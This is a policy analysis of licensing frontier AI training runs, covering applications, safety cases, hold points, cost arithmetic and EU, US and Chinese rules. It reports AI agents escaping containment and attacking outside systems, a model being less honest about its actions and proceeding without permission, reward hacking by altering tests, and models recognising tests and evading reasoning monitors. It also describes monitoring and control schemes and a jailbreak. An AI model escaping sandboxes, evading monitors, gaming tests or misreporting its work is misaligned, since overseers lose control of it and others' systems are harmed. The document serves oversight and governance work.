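Most of these proposals specify when a developer would need a license but not how the authority would decide whether to grant one. For example, a developer that has already trained several frontier models might apply for a license to start a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP 90 days from now. It plans several months of pre-training, then reinforcement learning in which thousands of copies of the model will write and run code. The authority would have to judge the application before there is a model to test.

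### What the application can contain

Belfield expects a risk assessment before training to include evidence of the model's likely capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. The authority would also want to know when the developer will stop the run and how it will contain the model.

| Part of the application | What the authority can check | What it still won't know |
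| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned compute | Model design, number of tokens, chip reservations | Whether the developer will later extend the run |
| Data and training tasks | Sources, filters, programs that score the model's attempts | What the model will learn from them |
| Predicted capabilities | Forecasts from smaller models, tests of earlier ones | Abilities that break the trend |
| Security of the weights | Buildings, access controls, results of mock thefts | Flaws that nobody has found, disloyal staff |
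| Containment | Whether existing models can escape | Whether a stronger model can |
| Evaluation plan | Choice of tests, timing, who runs them | Whether the model will recognize the tests |
| Stopping rules | Limits, who can halt the run, practice shutdowns | Whether managers will obey the rules under pressure |

The authority can check a lot because the company already exists. Officials can interview the staff, try to break into the data center and time a practice shutdown.

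The scoring programs for reinforcement learning are among the most useful things to examine before training, because they determine which behavior the training strengthens. If a program rewards an agent that passes a coding test by altering the test, the model will learn to cheat. Reviewers can read the programs and see how earlier models behaved on the same tasks. They will still miss some flaws, since a stronger model may find a way to cheat that earlier models did not.

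Earlier models can also be a poor guide to behavior. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model so far, meaning the one most likely to act as its developers intended. By the end of the month, the company had canceled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained that the new model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to continue without permission. An official judging the plan for GPT-6.1 Astra would have had its predecessor's good results as evidence.

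An evaluation plan may also need to change. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers during training, so it built another version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. A permit should therefore name the abilities that the developer must test and let the authority replace the tests.

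### Building a safety case for a training run

The developer can organize this material into a safety case. A safety case applies only to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For a training run, that context is the developer's own computers, with a stated set of tools and network connections. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies safety cases to development, including training and fine-tuning.

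The developer first makes an overall claim, for example that the run will not cause serious harm outside the company, and then lists the ways that claim could be false. Thieves might steal the weights, an agent might attack someone else's computers, or an employee might use the unfinished model to plan a crime. For each possibility, the developer makes a narrower claim and provides evidence for it. The authority has to check the evidence and whether the list is complete.

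The simplest safety case is that a model is too weak to do serious harm. Anthropic has sketched hypothetical safety cases for when tests can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, or that it is hiding abilities and undermining its monitors. A developer applying to train a new frontier model is in a similar position, and has to show that its safeguards would work even if the model turned out stronger than forecast.

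OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

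OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, management and the investigation of incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognize when they are being tested, and setting limits that would block further training. It would also keep agents' records in storage that nobody can edit, and hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders so that training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run. Staff would record dissents, list the remaining risks and remain able to return to an earlier checkpoint.

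These guidelines would make a useful first draft of an application form, but they leave out pre-training, and everyone who approves the run works for the company. thezvi would add the board and some technical staff to the approvers, and doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

### One claim and its weakest link

The applicant in the example might claim that no agent will cause serious harm outside the company during reinforcement learning. It could support this with evidence about containment, monitoring and the behavior of earlier models.

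For containment, the developer could cut its training cluster off from the internet and show that its best existing models can't get out of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such tests, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

For monitoring, the developer could stage violations and report how many its software caught. In August, OpenAI introduced a system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful investigators. It is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore have an hour to act after the software first flagged it. The September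 guidelines propose pausing the run automatically, which would shorten that time.

The third kind of evidence comes from "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried in none.

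The main weakness of this evidence is that it all comes from models that already exist. A sandbox that contains them may not contain the next one. Good behavior in a honeypot is even less reassuring if the model can tell it is in one. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did and, in some tests, was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning.

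The developer also can't multiply the failure rates of its safeguards unless the failures are unrelated. If an agent has a 2% chance of escaping and the monitors fail 5% of the time, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance of an undetected escape. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitors would miss half of such agents, the chance is 1%, ten times as high. The authority should therefore ask how well the monitors catch the agents most able to escape.

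Outside assessors can check parts of the argument. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to examine whether:

- training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong tests can provoke such behavior
- models have attempted it during internal use
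- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Such findings could support the company's next application, but they are about existing models and training, so someone would still have to judge whether they apply to the next run.

The assessors also depend partly on the company for information. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and say that auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. A permitting authority would have the same difficulty unless it could inspect the company's records and computers itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that a company could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without honestly confronting the risks. It would help if the authority could reject inadequate reports, provided its staff could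 recognize them.

### Hold points and staged permission

The authority does not have to approve the whole run on the strength of the first application. It can approve a limited amount of training and make the developer stop at hold points until new evidence arrives. A permit for the run in the example might look like this:

| Hold point | New evidence | What the authority could allow next |
| --- | --- | --- |
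| Before the run | The application | The first 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| After 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Tests of a briefly fine-tuned checkpoint | The rest of pre-training |
| End of pre-training | Tests of the pre-trained model, including attempts to escape | A small reinforcement learning run |
| After the small run | The model's behavior on real training tasks, the monitors' performance | The full reinforcement learning run |
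| End of training | Tests of the finished model | Internal use, with conditions |

How much a hold point helps depends on how reliably its tests catch dangerous models. Suppose the authority initially sees a 10% chance that the run will produce a model too dangerous for the planned safeguards. Its tests catch 80% of such models and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is too dangerous falls to about 2.4%. If it fails, the chance rises to about 47%, which is a good reason to stop and investigate. But if the model recognizes the tests and they catch only 40% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6.9%.

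A hold point needs a rule for what happens when a test gives a bad result. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form, in which a developer whose model has a certain capability must delay development or deployment until certain safeguards are in place. Some companies have already adopted versions of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three policies and finds that they include tests during training and conditions for halting development. Writing the conditions into a permit would stop the company from relaxing them when they became inconvenient.

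OpenAI imposed a hold point on itself after the Hugging Face incident. It suspended work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each task before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold as of August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company wanted to use smaller runs to study the model's behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

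OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new security and safety requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It estimated that monitoring, one of the safeguards, added about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored.

The episode shows that a company can stop a major run and use smaller ones to gather evidence. It is a weaker precedent for regulation, because OpenAI chose the requirements and decided that it had met them. Its announcements describe the kinds of evidence it wanted but not what results would be good enough. In September, less than a month after the restart, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company again paused training on its most capable models. By November, it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal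 use to release.

In an essay on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and can't tell when the run really begins. A regulator that held the application and issued the permit would know both dates.

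Amodei also wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run. According to UA.News, his plan would let the regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, but would not necessarily require companies to get approval before they begin training.

### The comparison with drug approval

Advocates of AI licensing often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a company to run certain experiments and bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly.

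One of their reasons is that an AI product is hard to define, since developers keep changing their models. They also argue that the possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them reliable probabilities, that harm can spread well beyond a product's users, and that responsibility is divided among many companies.

Drug trials provide evidence that AI reviewers don't have. A first trial typically gives the drug to a few dozen people to study safety and doses. Later trials involve hundreds and then often thousands of patients, and many include a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the drug. Researchers expose more people only after seeing the earlier results. The direct harm is mostly limited to volunteers, whereas an AI agent that escapes during a test can harm people who had no part in it. An AI model might also recognize a test and behave differently until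 the test is over, which a drug can't do.

One proposal is that AI regulators should copy the step in drug regulation that comes before human trials. Before testing a new drug on people, an American company files an application with laboratory and animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The FDA generally has 30 days to object. Like an authority reviewing a training run, it has to decide from indirect evidence whether an experiment can begin, and it can stop the experiment later. Tests on small models are roughly equivalent to the animal tests, and both can mislead.

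Another reply is that regulation helped create the evidence that drug regulators now use. Since 1938, American companies have had to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug, but the rules setting out three phases of human trials date from 1963. Carpenter and Ezell likewise expect better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI rules to make approval more workable. An AI authority could start with crude evidence and improve it, although its early decisions would often be wrong. The drug comparison therefore supports a series of small permissions better than one decision before training.

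### Burden of proof, deadlines and silence

Under prior approval, the developer has to show that its run is acceptably safe, whereas an authority that could only object to runs would have to show that they were dangerous. Because neither side has a model to test, who bears the burden of proof will decide many cases. OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts also puts the burden on whoever wants to continue, since staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is a false alarm.

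The law also has to define an acceptable level of risk. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, argues that a company should be allowed to run reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, however hard that is. For his part, thezvi would accept some expected damage if its size were limited and the company could pay for it, but he treats possibly catastrophic damage differently. Requiring an absolute guarantee would in practice ban such training, because nobody can prove that a sandbox has no undiscovered flaws. The distinction thezvi draws is more workable, though the authority would still have to decide how large the damage could get.

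A deadline protects the developer from indefinite delay. In the example, officials might have 15 days to check that the application is complete and another 45 to decide, leaving the developer 30 days to meet any conditions before the planned start. The clock would normally stop while the authority waited for missing information. If the authority received 20 applications a year and each occupied one team for 60 days, it would need at least four teams.

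The consequence of a regulator missing its deadline matters more than the deadline's length. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. This kept the drug off the American market until doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug before it could be sold.

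Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be risky for a large training run, because an overloaded authority might miss the deadline on the most complicated applications. Automatic refusal avoids that risk but gives officials little reason to hurry. As a compromise, the developer could continue work it already has permission for but not pass the next hold point until the authority replies. If the deadline passed, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, but not to treat the delay as approval.

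### When a delay is worth its cost

Even a prompt review can be expensive if it leaves a large cluster idle. At $2 per chip-hour, 200,000 chips cost about $10 million a day. A 60-day delay would then cost $600 million. If the review halves the chance of a $100 billion loss, the break-even probability is:

(days of delay × daily cost) ÷ (share of risk removed × size of loss)

= $600 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 1.2%

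On these assumptions, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of the loss without a review is above 1.2%. That threshold changes a lot when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.2% |
| Review removes only a tenth of the risk | 6% |
| Delay costs $50 million a day | 6% |
| Loss would be $1 trillion | 0.12% |
| Developer can use 45 of the 60 days for preparation it had to do anyway | 0.3% |

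All of these inputs are uncertain. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) quotes outside experts as saying that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face breach probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the cost of delaying its models. Nobody has measured how much risk an official review of a training run would remove, because no authority has carried one out under a permit law.

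The probability of the loss is the hardest to estimate. A risk of 1.2% per run would mean about an 11% chance of at least one $100 billion loss over ten runs. No known training run has caused a loss that large, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even 100 comparable runs without such a loss would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per run was below about 3%. It would take about 250 runs to bring that limit down to 1.2%. Past runs are also a poor sample because they produced weaker models than the one in the application.

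Experts can estimate risk by considering how a disaster might happen, but they have little data to check their estimates against. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticizes AI companies' safety frameworks for setting numerical thresholds for catastrophe without rigorous justification. She adds that a disaster could come from several models acting together or through a long chain of causes, so an estimate for one model alone could be too low.

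An authority that can't estimate the probability of harm can still reduce the delay a review causes. If the developer applies while it is building the cluster and testing smaller models, the review may delay the run by only a few days. A much smaller risk would then be enough to justify the review.

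## What existing laws require before and during training

Several laws already require developers to give authorities some of the material that would go into a permit application, but none makes a developer wait for an official's decision before starting a training run. New York and Illinois come closest, because from January 2027 a large developer may not develop a frontier model in either state until it has filed a form.

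### Notice under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, as published by the European Commission, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, explains why notice can be due before the model meets the threshold. Training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate compute in advance, so they know early that a model will cross the threshold. If the Commission learns of a model that the developer didn't report, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

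The notice can still arrive after training has started. The earlier example was a run of 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 56 days. If the developer completed its estimate the day before the run began, and training went at a steady pace, the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the sixth day, but the two-week deadline for the notice would not fall until the thirteenth, with almost a quarter of the training done. A company that reserves 50,000 chips usually knows much earlier that it will exceed the threshold, so in most cases the notice should be due before the run.

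The developer doesn't need a reply. Even if the Commission rejects an argument that the model poses no systemic risk, training can continue.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. The office can demand technical documents, evaluate models, require corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

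The office would normally start by asking for information and, if the answers are insufficient, could run its own evaluation, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It could then tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission therefore has something like a veto over selling a model in the EU. It has no explicit power to halt a training run, although it might argue in a particular case that a pause was necessary to reduce a systemic risk.

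### Whether the EU rules cover unreleased models

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with a duty to give notice before training. The most sensible reading is that a developer must give early notice of a model it intends to offer in the EU. A model it never intends to offer there may fall outside the Act. It is unclear how the Act treats models still being tested, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

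*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act applies. The case is the first serious test of the law. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

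The official's reading of the text seems weak. Placing a model on the market normally means supplying it to someone, and agents that break into another company's servers are not a product that anyone has supplied. The Commission would have a better case if the escaped model were a version of one already on sale in the EU. Even if courts accepted the official's reading, the rules would apply only after containment had failed, so they would achieve little of what prior approval is meant to achieve.

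### EU enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives August 29. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

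OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later sent both companies formal questions. In November it asked for more information, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

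As of December 4, 2026, no fine or market restriction is known to have been imposed under these rules. The office may also struggle to check the answers it gets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, and tens of models may soon be above the threshold. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers themselves declare. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

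### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws apply above 10²⁶ operations and reserve most duties for "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The new firm in the earlier example, which has no revenue, would have few duties until release. It would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover the theft of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. Every three months, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments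 of risk from internal use. These duties apply even to models that are never released to the public, but developers don't have to announce a planned training run, and they only have to report on a new model when they deploy it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer commits in its framework to stop training after a certain test result but continues anyway, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives voluntary hold points some legal force, but the company decides what to promise and can later weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

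Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the term is defined narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify only under the remaining part, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents evaded their isolation, but OpenAI could dispute whether the agents deceived the company and whether the risk rose enough.

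New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and repeats most of the California law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the same limit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

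The New York and Illinois laws both add a requirement that looks like a license. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but doesn't have to describe a planned run. One filing covers every run for two years in New York or one year in Illinois, unless the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

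Neither law lets officials refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. Officials can prescribe what the statement contains, so they could perhaps ask for notice of planned runs without new legislation. To turn the filing into a license, legislators would have to add a safety standard and a power to refuse. They would probably also have to raise the penalty for not filing, which is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. The daily penalty would total $90,000 over a 90-day run, while the idle cluster in the earlier example cost about $10 million a day. The rule also applies only to activity in the state, so a company that trains its model in Texas could file just before offering it to New Yorkers.

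From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor's report covers the company's internal controls and whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The audit checks whether the company follows its stated procedures. The auditor could warn that the next training run was too dangerous but could not stop it.

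No penalties are known to have been imposed under SB 53 as of December 4, 2026, and the other two laws are not yet in effect. The federal government may try to block all three. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

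### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to disclose more useful information before training than any American law now in force does. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. Companies had to report ongoing and planned training above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the run and the weights from theft, and the results of tests in which experts tried to provoke dangerous behavior.

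The order also required companies to report the location and power of any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, such a cluster could complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Officials could have compared the cluster reports with the training reports to find owners who had a cluster large enough for a frontier run but had not reported one, though the order gave officials no power to reject a run. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

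California's SB 1047 would have set conditions for training without requiring anyone's approval. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train one, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the attorney general.

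A developer that met these conditions could have begun training immediately. If it had misjudged them, the state could have sued, but in most cases only after harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent. Compared with a permit, this would have avoided delays and required less expertise from the state. But the developer alone would have judged its safeguards before training, when they were easiest to correct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

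### China's filing rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people has to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, the filing works much like a license for release, because regulators test the model's answers and a company can't launch until they accept the filing.

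The measures regulate training only indirectly. Developers must use lawful sources of data, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal information. A 2024 technical standard calls for a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. A company that ignores these rules during training risks being refused permission to launch. But it needs no permission to start the run, and the measures don't cover models it develops but doesn't offer to the public. The tests also focus heavily on illegal and politically sensitive content, which has little to do with whether an agent might escape during reinforcement learning.

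### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer owes, and when | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | In force; no consent needed to train; Commission can restrict sale and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Published framework and quarterly risk summaries throughout; model report at release | In force; no veto; up to $1 million per violation |
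| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Company filing before developing, deploying or operating in the state; then as in California | From January 2027; no safety grounds for refusal; $1,000 a day for not filing, up to $3 million for repeated violations of other duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Company filing from 2027; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | From January 2027; refusal and penalties as in New York |
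| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biology); clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Reports on planned and ongoing training, security and tests | Revoked in 2025; no veto |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Security, shutdown ability and safety protocol before training | Vetoed in 2024; no permit |
| China's interim measures | Public services that could influence opinion | Data rules during development; assessment and filing before launch | In force; regulators can hold up launch but not training |

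### What notice achieves without a veto

Notice before a training run gives an authority time to find testers and ask about security while the developer can still easily change its plans. It also creates a record that officials can check later. If a company declares 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and officials find from its chip records that it used twice that, they can investigate the discrepancy.

The weakness is that training continues while officials respond to an alarming notice. Under the EU's rules, the Commission has to request information, evaluate the answers and identify a duty that the developer has broken. In the 56-day example, suppose the notice arrives on day 13, officials take two weeks to study it, and the company has 30 days to reply. The reply comes on day 57, when pre-training is over and the company already has weights that someone could steal.

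A waiting period of perhaps 60 days, modeled on the one in US merger law, would fix the timing. But the authority would also need the legal power to stop the run before the 60 days ended, and no law now in force grants it.

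## The United States' 2026 model review and proposed powers to stop a model

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market for almost three weeks, although Congress had passed no law on AI licensing. The government also began reviewing other models before release. Officials did not publish the standard models had to meet, so the episode gives some evidence of how review works when developers can't know the criteria in advance.

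### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Much of it is about defending government computers, but Section 3 sets up a review of frontier models. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and code-breaking, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

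The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," and can work with officials to choose those partners. Early access is partly meant to help companies that run critical infrastructure find and fix their own weaknesses. Tom's Hardware reports that a draft Trump abandoned in May had a 90-day window instead.

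The 30 days come before the first release to outside partners, which may be well before the public launch, but after the developer has done most of the training. The order gives officials no role before a training run. Designation also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a biological weapon would not be designated if it was bad at hacking.

Section 3 includes a disclaimer that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Another clause prevents companies from using the order to enforce rights against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had misclassified its model would need another legal basis for a challenge.

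The test is classified, so developers can find out whether a model is covered only by approaching the government, as the newsletter hightechir notes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Companies also have a commercial reason to take part, because the government helps choose who gets early access.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none. Both changes are sensible, and neither would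 require the NSA to reveal its test questions. But a developer would still not know before training whether its model would be covered.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

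The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak," a way to get around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. CyberScoop traces the concern to a threat intelligence report from Amazon. Anthropic watched a demonstration and concluded that the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in playing down the flaw.

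In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards to test them. None found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible against every safeguard in the industry, and that it would rely on monitoring to catch them.

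Officials then stopped a model they had helped to test, apparently because of the kind of weakness that Anthropic, its developer, had warned about. With a published rule, Anthropic could have known before the launch whether a narrow jailbreak would disqualify the model. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. If officials had a more precise standard in mind, other developers could not follow it without knowing what it was.

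### A disputed legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export because the item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

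The second provision is a poor fit for an order that covered foreign nationals from every country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers to questions, but not the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside its rules, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. As Mayer Brown notes, Congress was considering a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked this power.

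Commerce's best reply may be that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because foreign companies can distill the model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

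An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which made it less likely that a court would decide whether the department had that authority. The department could therefore try the same approach again with its authority still in doubt.

### How the suspension ended

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic said the approved organizations operated and defended critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

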